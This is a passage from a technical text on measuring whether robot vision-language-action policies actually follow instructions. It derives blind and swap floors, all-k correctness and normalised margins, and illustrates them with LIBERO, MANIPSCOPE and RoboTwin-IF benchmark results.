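In another case, the requested goal is one step of a longer task. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for the apple only, the robot put both on the tray in eight of ten episodes and stopped after the apple in two. A predicate that checked only for the apple would have counted ten successes. A program that ended each episode at the first completed goal would also have counted ten, because the robot would not have had time to reach for the banana.

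They also asked for the banana first and the apple second. The robot kept to its training order in four of the ten episodes. Both orders leave the same two fruits on the tray, so the tester has to log the sequence to know which order the robot followed.

Goals can also overlap because one movement satisfies both. If the stove is to the left of the plate, putting a bowl on the stove also puts it to the left of the plate. In a MANIPSCOPE scene with two bottles, the success rule required only that the requested bottle move farther than the other one, so a robot could succeed while carrying both. Li and colleagues found that the robot had moved the other bottle at least 5 cm in 119 of 574 successful episodes. Counting those episodes as failures would lower the success rate from 47.8% to 37.9%.

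The tester can find most of these problems before running the control:

1. Check every predicate in every starting layout. Then leave the robot still for the full time limit and check again, in case an object rolls or settles into a goal position. Remove any goal that is true in either check.
2. Replay a successful demonstration of each task, such as those that come with LIBERO, and check all the predicates throughout. For a new task without a demonstration, place the objects in their goal positions in the simulator, although this will not reveal goals that become true only on the way.
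3. Arrange the results in a table like the one for the kitchen, with demonstrations as rows and goals as columns. Any completion off the diagonal marks a pair of tasks that the predicates cannot separate.
4. Discard that pair or make the goal stricter. For the apple, the stricter goal would be that the apple is on the tray, the banana is not, and the robot has had time to continue.
5. Decide before the test how to count an episode that ends with two goals true. A separate category is safest, since assigning it to either task would hide the overlap.

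These checks cannot rule out accidents that depend on how a particular agent moves, such as a sweep of the arm that knocks a second object into the basket. Most of MANIPSCOPE's movement goals guard against this by requiring that the requested object be the first to move 5 cm and that it move farther than any wrong object. But this guard also fails an agent that picks up the wrong block, puts it back and then completes the request. Testers who use such a guard should therefore also report how often the requested goal was true at the end, whether or not the guard's conditions were met.

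## Calculating the floor when one scene has several goals

A tester can calculate the blind floor of a suite before running any agent on it. The only inputs are the agent's competence, c, and how often the tester requests each task in each starting scene.

### The formula

An instruction-blind agent chooses its task from the scene alone, so its choices have the same probabilities whatever the tester requests. Suppose that the tester requests task g in a share p(g | s) of the episodes that start from scene s, and that the agent attempts g there with probability q(g | s). The agent succeeds when it attempts the requested task and completes it, so its success rate in that scene is

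c × Σ_g q(g | s) × p(g | s)

The sum is a weighted average of the shares p(g | s), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An agent reaches that maximum by always attempting the task that the tester requests most often. If a share w(s) of all episodes starts from scene s, the best blind agent scores

blind floor = c × Σ_s w(s) × max_g p(g | s)

Suppose the tester in the test kitchen asks for the bowl on the plate in 50% of episodes, the bowl on the stove in 30% and an open cabinet in 20%. An agent that always puts the bowl on the plate scores 0.5c, which is 47.5% when its competence c is 95%. An agent that guesses in proportion to the requests scores 0.38c, or 36% at the same competence.

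In this formula, a scene includes everything the agent can see at the start, down to the exact position of each object. If the tester moves the bowl to a different spot for each task, each arrangement counts as a separate scene.

With one task per scene, the largest share is 1 and the floor is c. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the floor is c/10. The usual LIBERO average gives equal weight to four suites. If the scene identifies the task in all of them except LIBERO-Goal, the floor is (c + c + c + c/10) / 4, or 0.775c. An agent with 95% competence could then average 74% on LIBERO without reading the instructions.

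The exact figure is slightly lower, because one LIBERO-Long scene has two tasks and a blind agent can get only one of them right. The floor is therefore 0.9c for LIBERO-Long and 0.75c for the average. For suites that run every task equally often, a quicker way to calculate the floor is to multiply c by the number of distinguishable starting scenes and divide by the number of tasks. LIBERO has 30 such scenes and 40 tasks, which again gives 0.75c.

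### Comparison with measured scores

The formula comes close to the scores of an agent trained without instructions. Lian and colleagues used a network whose competence on each suite we can estimate from its scores with instructions. With those estimates, the formula predicts an average of 72.3%, and the version trained without instructions averaged 71.4%.

Agents trained with instructions vary more. The table compares the formula with two kinds of test. Xie and Alanwar gave unreadable text to an OpenVLA-OFT agent trained on all four suites, and Zhan and colleagues gave the command "do something" to π0 with and without their modification.

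| Suite | Blind floor | OpenVLA-OFT, unreadable text (%) | π0, "do something" (%) | Modified π0, "do something" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | c | 82–86 | 29.2 | 79.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | c | 100 | 43.4 | 96.2 |
| LIBERO-Long | 0.9c | – | 30.2 | 69.4 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.1c | 10 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Average | 0.75c | – | 26.3 | 62.5 |

The unmodified π0 averaged 26.3%, which is far too low to serve as LIBERO's blind floor, since the modified version reached 62.5%. The formula describes the best possible blind agent, which recognises every scene and knows which task the tester requests most often there.

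The formula also applies to test suites built by swapping instructions. In Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO-Object test, each scene had one original and five swapped instructions, so the floor is c/6. FastWAM completed every original task and none of the swapped ones, so if all six count equally, it averages 16.7%, exactly its floor. π0.5 averages 26% against a floor of 16%.

### Why neither zero nor 1/k is a safe default

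In LIBERO-Goal, an agent that performs the same default task whatever the instruction can reach a 10% success rate. A tester who assumes that an agent without instructions would score zero would mistake that 10% for instruction following.

In a scene with k possible goals, the floor is 1/k only if the tester requests all k goals equally often, the starting scene gives no hint about which one will be requested, and no behaviour satisfies two of them.

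The floor rises when a test requests some goals more often than others. One MANIPSCOPE scene contains a red, a green and a blue block, and its standard test always requests the red one. An agent that prefers red blocks can succeed every time, so the floor is c, not c/3. The standard tests of two other scenes, each with two candidate blocks, show how much the choice of request matters. Li and colleagues ran twelve trained policies on both. The policies averaged 77.0% when the instruction requested the smaller block and 1.2% when it requested the block on the plate. Further tests showed that they mostly prefer the smaller block in the first scene and the block beside the plate in the second, whatever the instruction. Assuming a floor of c/2 in both scenes would wrongly suggest that the policies understand size and misunderstand plates.

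A scene's layout can also reveal the goal. A LIBERO-Object scene contains six objects that could go in the basket, so 1/k would be one in six. But Li and colleagues found that the target occupies one of only two positions across the ten tasks. An agent that always took the object in the more common position would be right at least half the time, and an agent that recognised the whole arrangement would always be right. The arrangement is easy to recognise because the target moves by at most 1.9 cm across the 50 starting states of a task. Zhao and colleagues warn of a related case in which only one object stands out or can be reached. In that case, k may be one in practice even with six objects on the table.

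Overlapping goals raise the floor because one behaviour can satisfy several requests. Suppose the tester requests "put the bowl on the stove", "put the bowl to the left of the plate" and "open the cabinet" equally often, and the stove is to the left of the plate. A blind agent that always puts the bowl on the stove scores 2c/3. A generous time limit can also raise the floor, as in VIMA-Bench, where agents could keep trying until they succeeded.

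Unequal competence across goals also affects the floor. If an agent completes one of two goals 95% of the time and the other 40%, its average competence is 67.5%, and half of that is about 34%. A blind agent would score 47.5% by always attempting the easier goal.

A more general formula covers both overlap and unequal competence. For each behaviour b that a blind agent could carry out, r(b, g, s) is the probability that b satisfies goal g from scene s:

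blind floor = Σ_s w(s) × max_b Σ_g p(g | s) × r(b, g, s)

If each behaviour satisfies a single goal with probability c, this reduces to the simpler formula.

### Two blind agents with the same average

Even a correct floor of 1/k can hide what an agent does. Suppose three goals are equally likely and competence is perfect. An agent that always takes the red block will score 1/3 on average, and so will one that picks a block at random.

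| Agent | Asked for red | Asked for green | Asked for blue | Average | All three followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes red | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| Follows instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The averages must be equal. A blind agent that takes object j with probability q_j satisfies the request for j with the same probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so their average over k requests is always 1/k. A robot with a fixed habit therefore gets the same average as one that picks at random, although a user could easily tell them apart.

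The last column uses a stricter score, which Li and colleagues call all-k correctness. The tester restores the same starting state k times, gives a different one of the k instructions each time, and counts the state as correct only if the agent follows all of them. A uniform random chooser is right with probability 1/k each time, so it follows all k instructions with probability k^(−k). It takes the same object every time with probability k^(1−k), because there are k objects it could repeat.

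| Goals in the scene, k | Follows every instruction (%) | Takes the same object every time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A blind agent can expect to score at most k^(−k) if its random choices are independent from run to run. It follows every instruction with probability q_1 × q_2 × … × q_k, and because these probabilities add up to 1, their product is largest when they are all equal. An agent with a fixed preference has at least one q_j of zero, so it scores zero. If the tester scores completed tasks instead of choices, a chance level of k^(−k) becomes c^k × k^(−k).

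The score can also be low for agents that usually follow instructions. An agent that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all three in a scene only 73% of the time. The tester therefore needs to know what a competent system scores on the same states before calling a result low.

### Target reassignment in MANIPSCOPE

In a test they call target reassignment, Li and colleagues applied this score to ten MANIPSCOPE scenes in which the robot has to pick up one of several objects. They replayed each starting state once for each candidate object, with the object poses, robot state and random seed unchanged, and once more with an empty instruction. They recorded the robot's choice using their 5 cm displacement rule.

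They tested twelve policies on ten starting states per scene and pooled the results from ten of the policies. They left out X-VLA because its developers had trained it on bare task names, so a normal sentence was unfamiliar input. They also left out π0 because it completed only 2 of 140 episodes on the training tasks related to these scenes. As a positive control, they ran their GPT-6 agent on five starting states per scene.

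The table gives the results by scene. "Chance" is the uniform random chooser, and "policies" covers the 100 combinations of ten policies and ten states. All figures are percentages except k and the last column.

| What the instructions request | k | Followed all: chance | Followed all: policies | Same object: chance | Same object: policies | Followed all: GPT-6 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
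| Red, green or blue block | 3 | 3.7 | 20 | 11.1 | 45 | 5 of 5 |
| Smaller or larger block | 2 | 25.0 | 3 | 50.0 | 88 | 4 of 5 |
| Smallest, medium or largest | 3 | 3.7 | 0 | 11.1 | 86 | 4 of 5 |
| Block on the plate or next to it | 2 | 25.0 | 2 | 50.0 | 95 | 5 of 5 |
| Block behind the can or farther from it | 2 | 25.0 | 1 | 50.0 | 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Cup on the tray or next to it | 2 | 25.0 | 4 | 50.0 | 82 | 4 of 5 |
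| One of four objects in a row | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 46 | 3 of 5 |
| Mug next to the bowl or farther from it | 2 | 25.0 | 5 | 50.0 | 76 | 5 of 5 |
| Block that is not red, or not blue | 2 | 25.0 | 1 | 50.0 | 81 | 5 of 5 |
| Leftmost, second from left or rightmost | 3 | 3.7 | 2 | 11.1 | 54 | 5 of 5 |
| All ten scenes | – | 16 | 3.9 | 33 | 68 | 44 of 50 |

The chance levels in the bottom row follow from the values of k. Six scenes have two candidates, three have three and one has four. The random chooser therefore follows every instruction in 16% of states, (6 × 25.0 + 3 × 3.7 + 0.4) / 10, and takes the same object every time in 33%, (6 × 50.0 + 3 × 11.1 + 1.6) / 10. Nearly all of the 16% comes from the scenes with two candidates.

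Across 1,000 states, the policies followed every instruction on 3.9% and moved the same object first under every instruction on 67.9%. They moved nothing under any instruction on about 5%, and the remaining 23% were mixed. The GPT-6 agent followed every instruction on 88% of its states, so the requests were clear and the objects were within the robot's reach.

A plain average over instructions would not have shown how the policies differed from random choice. Across all ten scenes, the policies moved the requested object first in 1,045 of 2,500 runs, or 42%. A blind agent that always moves something would average 40%, whether it has a fixed preference or chooses at random.

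The pooled score can also make a policy that follows some instructions look as if it were guessing. LingBot-VA followed every instruction on 17% of its states, almost the same as the random chooser's 16%. But it followed all three colour instructions on ten of ten states, where chance is 3.7%, and followed every instruction on only 7 of the 90 states in the other scenes. π0.5 followed all three colour instructions on six of ten states. Both policies can evidently select a block by its colour, but rarely by its size or its position relative to another object. Testers should therefore compare each scene's score with the chance level for that scene.

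### Why a score below chance points to a preference

A consistent preference explains a score below chance better than the idea that the policies are worse than random or do the opposite of what they are told. Suppose an agent takes the smaller of two blocks 90% of the time, whatever the instruction. It follows both instructions with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, well below the random chooser's 25%. It takes the same block twice with probability 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%.

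The results for the size scene look much like this. The policies moved the requested block first in 89 of 100 runs when it was the smaller one and in 8 of 100 when it was the larger one. In the plate scene, they moved the requested block in 99 of 100 runs when it was next to the plate and in 2 of 100 when it was on the plate. The two rates average close to 50% in each scene, as they would for any blind agent with two equally frequent goals.

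A low score alone does not prove a preference, since a robot that never moved would also score zero. In the scene with the can, the policies moved nothing on 34 of 100 states, so the low score there is weak evidence of which block they preferred. The tester also needs to report how often the agent took the same object every time and how often it took nothing.

A low score also doesn't prove that an agent ignores its instructions. Li and colleagues tested versions of two VLAs, π0.5 and StarVLA, on LIBERO-Object. Neither agent took the same object under every instruction in any of 100 states, but π0.5 followed every instruction in only three states and StarVLA in none. When the instruction named an object in a position that had never held a target, π0.5 went to where that object had been when it was the target in training in 295 of 400 runs, and StarVLA did so in 391 of 400. The instruction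 changed where the agents went, but they seem to have learned each object's name as a position on the table.

### Controls for the scene and for motor skill

The MANIPSCOPE scenes were new to the policies, so an unfamiliar layout might have caused the failures. Li and colleagues therefore gave swapped instructions in three unmodified RoboTwin training tasks. Two involve ranking or stacking red, green and blue blocks, and the third ranking blocks by size. To make sure the policies were working properly in their simulator, they drew conclusions only from those whose success under the training instructions matched the published results within sampling error.

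Six policies passed this check on the colour tasks. When told to pick up the blue block, five of them never moved it first in a combined 100 runs, and moved the red block first in 99. The sixth, π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs. On the size task, Li and colleagues drew conclusions from eight policies. When told to pick up the largest block, these policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. In 112 of the 160 runs, they went on to complete the original ranking task without being told to. An unfamiliar scene cannot explain these results.

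In all three tasks, the policies favored the block moved first in the training demonstrations. Li and colleagues had predicted this for the size task before they saw its results. They did not retrain a policy on demonstrations in a different order, so the cause is uncertain. The smallest block may also just be the easiest to grasp.

Lack of motor skill is the other obvious explanation. Li and colleagues ran the policies on ten training tasks that use the same skills as the reassignment scenes. Nine of the ten pooled policies had a success rate of at least 70% on nine or more of these tasks. The researchers then removed the six combinations of policy and scene in which a related training task had a success rate below 30%. The share of states where the policy followed every instruction fell slightly, to 3.1%, so the weak performers had not lowered the result.

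Another experiment tested skill within the new scenes. The GPT-6 agent read the instruction and moved the open gripper to the requested object, and then a VLA called DM0.5 took over. Working alone in the three scenes used, DM0.5 had not followed every instruction on any state. With the agent's help, it followed every instruction on seven of ten states in one scene, six in another and three in the third. DM0.5 could therefore pick up many of the requested objects once the agent had chosen them, although the experiment covered only one policy in three scenes.

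The size task also shows a misleading drop in success with an empty instruction. Without an instruction, the ten policies moved the smallest block first in 164 of 200 runs, compared with 193 under the training instructions. But they completed the ranking task in only 71 runs, compared with 161. Their success rate more than halved without the text, although their first choice barely depended on it.

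### Building a low floor into a suite

Many of these problems disappear if the designer builds the suite around shared starting scenes. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboTwin-IF, a benchmark that follows the rule "different goals, same initial observation". Its generator fixes the layout of a scene once and uses it for every goal. In one pair of instructions, the target is either the white shoe or the brown shoe. In another, the robot has to place a toy car either between two objects or to the right of both.

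The generator keeps a pair only if the two instructions differ in exactly one respect, such as colour or destination. A scripted robot then attempts every task, and the program checks each run against all of the scene's goals, including those not requested in the instruction. It labels the run intended, other, ambiguous (several goals were met) or failed. A task enters the collection only if at least two of three runs are labelled intended, which removes goals that overlap when a competent robot carries them out.

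Ji and colleagues also checked the whole collection for leaks. Neither the leftmost nor the rightmost object is the correct one to handle in more than 43% of goals, so a rule such as "always take the leftmost" would usually fail.

Their test uses 50 scenes with two instructions each and ten runs per instruction, so the floor is c/2. They trained three world-action models on demonstrations of only one instruction from each scene. The table gives success rates in percent, where c is the rate under the demonstrated instruction.

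| Model | Demonstrated instruction | Other instruction | Average | Floor, c/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 90.8 | 9.0 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| LingBot-VA | 78.8 | 9.6 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| OpenWAM | 99.0 | 7.6 | 53.3 | 49.5 |

All three averages are within five points of the floor. OpenWAM mostly repeated the task it had seen in training, though its 53.3% might look like a respectable score on a hard benchmark. Ji and colleagues then added a training signal that taught the models to locate the requested object or destination in the image. With this signal, OpenWAM's success under the other instruction rose to 54.4%, and its average over both instructions rose to 76%.

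The small excess over the floor may not all be instruction following. Before the extra training, InternW0-Δ completed none of the other instructions when they named a different object to pick up, but 18% when they named a different destination. It may have used the instruction to choose the destination, or it may have aimed for the usual place and missed. Some pairs of destinations are also close together. In three scenes, for example, the two destinations are to the right of an object and behind it, so an object placed diagonally might satisfy either instruction, depending on how strict the success check is.

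A shared starting scene prevents leaks, but with two goals the floor is still about 50% for a competent agent. Some RoboTwin-IF scenes support three or four goals, which lowers the floor to c/3 or c/4.

### A procedure for setting the floor

1. Group the episodes by starting scene. Put two episodes in the same group only if their starting images and robot positions give no clue to the task. If each task has its own arrangement of objects, each arrangement is a separate scene.
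2. Count how often the test requests each goal in each scene, using the actual episodes and not the list of possible goals. Note the largest share.
3. Replay demonstrations to find overlapping goals. If one behaviour satisfies several goals, add up their shares. Check too whether the time limit allows the agent to complete several tasks in one episode.
4. Estimate competence from episodes in which the agent clearly attempted the task. Success in a multi-goal suite is a poor substitute, because an agent that always performs one of ten tasks perfectly scores only 10% there. If competence is unknown, set c to 1, which gives the highest possible floor.
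5. Multiply each scene's largest share by c, and average the results with the same weights as the published score. Where competence differs between goals, use the behaviour with the highest expected success. Report the floor for each suite separately before averaging.
6. Compare the calculated floor with measured blind scores, from an agent trained without instructions if possible and otherwise from unreadable text. If a measured score is clearly higher, look for a leak or an overlap that the calculation missed, and use the higher figure. If it is lower, keep the calculated floor, since the measured agent may just have been a poor blind agent.
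7. Where a scene has k goals, also run all k instructions from the same starting state and report how often the agent follows every one. Compare this with k^(−k) for that scene, and with a positive control on the same states.
8. Publish the success rate for each instruction, how often the agent chose the same object every time, and how often it chose nothing.

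## Reading the margin above the floor

The margin above the floor depends on how often the agent follows its instructions, but also on its motor skill, on how many goals share a scene, and on which floor the tester subtracts. A margin of 79 points over the blind floor therefore does not mean that the agent follows 79% of its instructions. A small model of the agent separates these influences.

### Following, defaulting and completing

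Suppose every scene allows k goals and the tester requests each equally often. In each episode, the agent follows the instruction with probability q. Otherwise it attempts a default task, which is one of the k goals and does not depend on the instruction. It completes whatever it attempts with probability c, its competence.

Under the correct instruction, the agent attempts the requested task if it follows the instruction, or if it ignores the instruction and its default happens to be that task. Such a coincidence occurs for one request in k on average, whether the agent has a fixed default or picks at random. Therefore

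success = c × [q + (1 − q)/k]

Under a swapped instruction, the tester still scores the original task. An agent that follows the new instruction does something else, so the original task gets done only by default:

swap floor = c × (1 − q)/k

The blind floor is c/k, as for any suite with k equally frequent goals. Subtracting each floor from the success rate gives two margins:

margin over the swap floor = cq

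margin over the blind floor = cq × (1 − 1/k)

With c = 0.98, q = 0.9 and k = 10, the agent succeeds in 89.2% of episodes. The swap floor is 1.0% and the blind floor 9.8%, so the margins are 88.2 and 79.4 points. The table varies q and k and holds c at 0.98. All columns after the first two are percentages or percentage points.

| q | k | Success | Swap floor | Blind floor | Margin over swap floor | Margin over blind floor |
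|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 53.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 49.0 | 44.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 89.2 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 88.2 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 98.0 | 0 | 9.8 | 98.0 | 88.2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 93.1 | 4.9 | 49.0 | 88.2 | 44.1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 98.0 | 9.8 | 98.0 | 88.2 | 0 |

The swap floor depends on the agent and falls to zero for a perfect follower, which never does a task it was not told to do. Apart from the factor c, the blind floor depends only on the suite, so it stays at 9.8% however well the agent follows instructions. The last two rows use the same agent as the third, but the suite requests only two goals per scene, then one. The margin over the swap floor stays at 88.2 points, while the margin over the blind floor falls to zero.

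One experiment supports multiplying by c. When Xie and Alanwar degraded the camera image in LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT's success at the instructed task fell by the same proportion at every level of text quality. The model predicts this if a poor image lowers competence without changing q.

### The same subtraction in memory research

Psychologists have used this subtraction to study memory. People may call a word "old" because they recollect studying it or because it feels familiar, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Larry Jacoby developed the process dissociation procedure to measure the two influences separately (Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*).

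*Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* describes one version. Participants study words in red or green, then see them in white and must accept only the words from one colour. For those words, recollection and familiarity both favour the answer "old". For words from the other colour, familiarity still favours "old", but recollecting the colour leads to the correct answer, "new". The estimates of recollection, R, and familiarity, F, are

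R = p(included) − p(excluded)

F = p(excluded) / (1 − R)

where each p is the rate at which participants accept words of that kind. These are the equations for the agent with perfect competence, with R in place of q and F in place of 1/k. The correct instruction is the condition in which following and defaulting can lead to the same task, and the swapped instruction sets them against each other.

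Balota notes that the procedure needs strong assumptions, such as the independence of the two processes, and that these have been controversial. The robot version needs a similar assumption, which real robots often violate. When the agent does not follow the instruction, it must carry out its default behavior as often and as well under the wrong instruction as under the right one.

### Dividing by the largest possible margin

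A perfect follower scores c, so the largest possible margin over the blind floor is c minus that floor. Dividing by it removes the effects of skill and of the number of goals:

normalised margin = (success − blind floor) / (c − blind floor) = q

In the worked example, 79.4 / 88.2 gives 0.9. For the swap floor, the tester divides the margin by c.

In one real-robot scene, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 mainly to pick up a can of Coke from a table that also held Sprite and Fanta, then requested each can ten times. The robot went for the requested can in 29 of the 30 episodes and picked it up in 20. In the remaining episode, it picked up the Coke when asked for the Fanta. It therefore picked up a can in 21 of 30 episodes, so c is about 0.70 and the blind floor is 23%. Its success rate was 67%, so the normalised margin is 43.3 / 46.7, or 0.93. Nine of the ten failures were failed attempts to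 pick up the right can, so the 67% success rate does not mean that the robot often ignored its instructions.

This calculation works because Fang and colleagues recorded attempts as well as completions. Without a separate estimate of c, a tester might use the success rate itself as the ceiling, but then the numerator and denominator would be identical and any agent above the floor would score 1. Using 100% as the ceiling would make the score depend on skill again, and the Coke, Sprite and Fanta result would drop from 0.93 to 0.57.

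Division also misleads when the floor is close to the ceiling. In LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4% with the instruction and 98.2% without it. If the ceiling is 100%, the normalised margin is 0.2 / 1.8, or 11%. But 0.2 points is one episode in 500, so one more failure with the instruction would have reduced the margin to zero. When a suite leaves almost no room for the instruction to matter, the tester should report the two scores instead of the ratio.

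### The largest margin in LIBERO

Fang and colleagues ran three VLAs on the ordinary LIBERO suites, with the correct instruction and with no instruction. Each cell shows the success rate with the correct instruction minus the success rate with no instruction, in percentage points.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.6 − 83.2 = 14.4 | 96.8 − 28.0 = 68.8 | 98.8 − 68.2 = 30.6 |
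| LIBERO-Object | 98.4 − 98.2 = 0.2 | 98.8 − 26.8 = 72.0 | 98.2 − 56.6 = 41.6 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 − 10.0 = 87.9 | 95.8 − 3.4 = 92.4 | 98.0 − 10.2 = 87.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 94.5 − 85.0 = 9.5 | 85.2 − 15.6 = 69.6 | 92.4 − 71.6 = 20.8 |
| Average | 97.1 − 69.1 = 28.0 | 94.2 − 18.5 = 75.7 | 96.9 − 51.7 = 45.2 |

LIBERO-Goal contributes 22.0 points of OpenVLA-OFT's 28.0-point average margin (its own margin of 87.9, divided by four suites), and the other three suites together contribute 6.0. The average is therefore not evidence that instructions matter moderately in every suite. The next table splits all three averages in this way and adds the results under LIBERO-CF's alternative instructions.

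| Measure | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin (points) | 75.7 | 45.2 | 28.0 |
| From LIBERO-Goal (points) | 23.1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| From the other three suites (points) | 52.6 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| LIBERO-CF: touched the requested object (%) | 28.8 | 30.8 | 4.7 |
| LIBERO-CF: completed the requested task (%) | 9.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 |

π0 has a much larger margin than π0.5, even though π0.5 touched the requested object slightly more often and completed more of the requested tasks. The ranking by margin comes almost entirely from the suites where an agent can tell the task from the scene. LIBERO-Goal, where an agent needs the instruction to do well, contributes nearly the same amount to all three averages.

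An agent that never sees an instruction could score 0.75c on LIBERO as a whole. Given this calculated blind floor, the instruction can raise the best possible average by only 0.25c, or about 24 points. At most 2.4 of those points can come from the three suites other than LIBERO-Goal, yet π0 gained 52.6 points there. Most of its margin therefore reflects how badly π0 does without its text, not how much the tasks require an instruction.

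π0 might still have depended on the text to choose its tasks, even though a blind agent could have managed without it. A perfect follower that waits when it receives no instruction would have an even larger margin. The swapped instructions show that this explanation fits some suites much better than others. π0's margins in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object are similar, at 68.8 and 72.0 points. In the corresponding LIBERO-CF suites, it touched the requested object in 70.9% and 6.0% of episodes.

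For π0.5, the margin is larger where the rate of touching the requested object is lower. Its margins are 41.6 points in LIBERO-Object, 30.6 in LIBERO-Spatial and 20.8 in LIBERO-Long, while its touch rates are 11.4%, 39.3% and 51.6%, respectively. This comparison is rough because the longer tasks may give the gripper more chances to touch something by accident, but it does not support the idea that a larger drop without text means better instruction following.

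SmolVLA is a more extreme case. In tests by Grant and colleagues, it failed completely in LIBERO-Object when given an empty instruction, which gave it a margin of 89 points. But in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, SmolVLA was one of three VLAs whose gripper went to the location of the scene's own task when the instruction requested another object. The two studies may have used differently trained versions. Even so, an agent can need some text to move and still ignore which object the text names.

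Normalising these margins makes them more misleading. With a ceiling of 100%, OpenVLA-OFT's average scores give a normalised margin of 28.0 / 30.9, or 91%, although the agent touched the requested object in only 4.7% of LIBERO-CF episodes. Calculating the ratio for each suite and then averaging gives 64% from the same data. π0's normalised margin in LIBERO-Object is 98%, but it completed none of the requested tasks in CF-Object. The normalised margin equals q only if the floor is the true blind floor, not a poor score with blank text.

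### Reading the score and the floor together

The table gives the likely meaning of each combination and a test that would help to settle it.

| Pattern | Example | What it may mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, high floor | OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Object: 98.4% with the instruction, 98.2% without | The suite does not need the instruction, so success says nothing about whether the agent follows it. If the high floor is a swap floor, the agent ignores the instruction | Swap the instruction and score both tasks |
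| High score, low floor | OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Goal: 97.9% and 10.0% | In a multi-goal suite, the agent uses the instruction to choose among the tested tasks. In other suites, blank text may have disrupted it | Calculate the blind floor and compare |
| Low score, low floor | Full-length ALFRED tasks in new rooms: 0.5% and 0.2% | The agent lacks the skill to show what it chose | Score its first choice, or use shorter tasks |
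| Margin near zero | RoboCasa: 47.8% for the full model, about 45% for one trained without instructions | The scene gives away the task, or the agent ignores the instruction | Check whether the calculated floor is also close to the score |
| Score below the floor | π0.5 in LIBERO-Long: 92.4% with the correct instruction, 94.2% with random nouns | Chance, a default that the tester rarely requests, or a reference agent with more skill | Repeat the test and look at the results for each task |

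A low score is ambiguous even in a well-designed suite. In LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed 10 to 13% of the requested tasks when the text was unreadable, and 11% when the text was intact but Xie and Alanwar had degraded the camera image. With unreadable text, the agent skilfully carried out one default task. With the degraded image, it probably tried to follow the instruction but could not see well enough.

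The degraded-image result also shows why the floor should be calculated using a value of c from the same conditions. A tester who subtracted a fixed 10% would find a margin of one point and conclude that the agent ignored its instructions. But if competence had fallen to about 0.11, the blind floor would be only 1.1% and the margin would be about 10 points, nearly all that an agent with such low competence could achieve.

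When the margin is near zero because the agent can infer the task from the scene, a higher score under the correct instruction is weak evidence of better instruction following. Lian and colleagues raised success on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6% with their training method and took this as evidence that the method forces the agent to use language. But if a blind agent can already score close to c, raising q can increase success only slightly, and much of the gain may come from better motor control.

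Some RoboCasa tasks leave more room above the floor. In one, moving an object from a placemat to a bowl, the agent trained without instructions scored 32%, the full model 44% and the agent trained with the new method 62%. The instruction may well matter there, although the increase from 44% to 62% could come from q, c or both. Testing with swapped instructions in the same scenes would separate q from c.

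A score below the floor contradicts the model, because q cannot be negative. When the gap is small, chance is the obvious explanation. For example, π0.5 scored 98.8% in LIBERO-Spatial with the correct instruction and 99.0% with random nouns, a difference that chance is enough to explain. A large gap usually means that the agent's default differs from what the tester requests. The MANIPSCOPE policies, for instance, averaged 1.2% because the instruction named the block on the plate and they defaulted to the one beside it.

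### Where the model breaks

Under the model, a wrong instruction either redirects the agent or has no effect. In LIBERO-Object, the agent's default is nearly always the scene's own task, so the margin over the swap floor and the rate at which the agent completes the newly requested task should both equal cq. The results of Jiang and colleagues can be used to check whether the two match.

| Agent | Original task, correct instruction (%) | Original task, swapped instruction (%) | Margin over swap floor (points) | Requested task, swapped instruction (%) |
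|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 69.5 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 90.9 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 84.4 | 15.2 | 1.3 |

Every agent's margin is larger than the rate at which it completed the requested task. LingBot-VA completed the requested task in about one episode in 77, although its margin of 15.2 points would suggest that it follows about one swapped instruction in seven. The new instruction mostly made the agents fail at the old task. The completion rate for the requested task is therefore a safer estimate of cq than the margin, although this rate will be too low if the new task is harder for the agent.

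Unreadable text causes the same problem on a larger scale. Training the agent on some blank instructions would make them familiar, but it can also change the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with randomly blanked instructions, its success at the requested tasks in CF-Spatial fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and its success at the scene's own task rose from 56.9% to 86.5%. The tester should therefore use a separate agent as the blind reference and leave the agent under test unchanged.

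Unequal task difficulty mainly affects the blind floor. Suppose again that an agent completes one of two goals in 95% of attempts and the other in 40%, but always attempts the easier one. It scores 47.5%. Using its average competence in c/k gives a floor of 33.75% and a normalised margin of 0.41, although its q is zero. The general formula for the floor corrects this. The swap floor avoids the error because the tester compares the agent with itself on the same tasks. This agent attempts the easier task under either instruction, so swapping the instruction doesn't change its score and the difference is zero.

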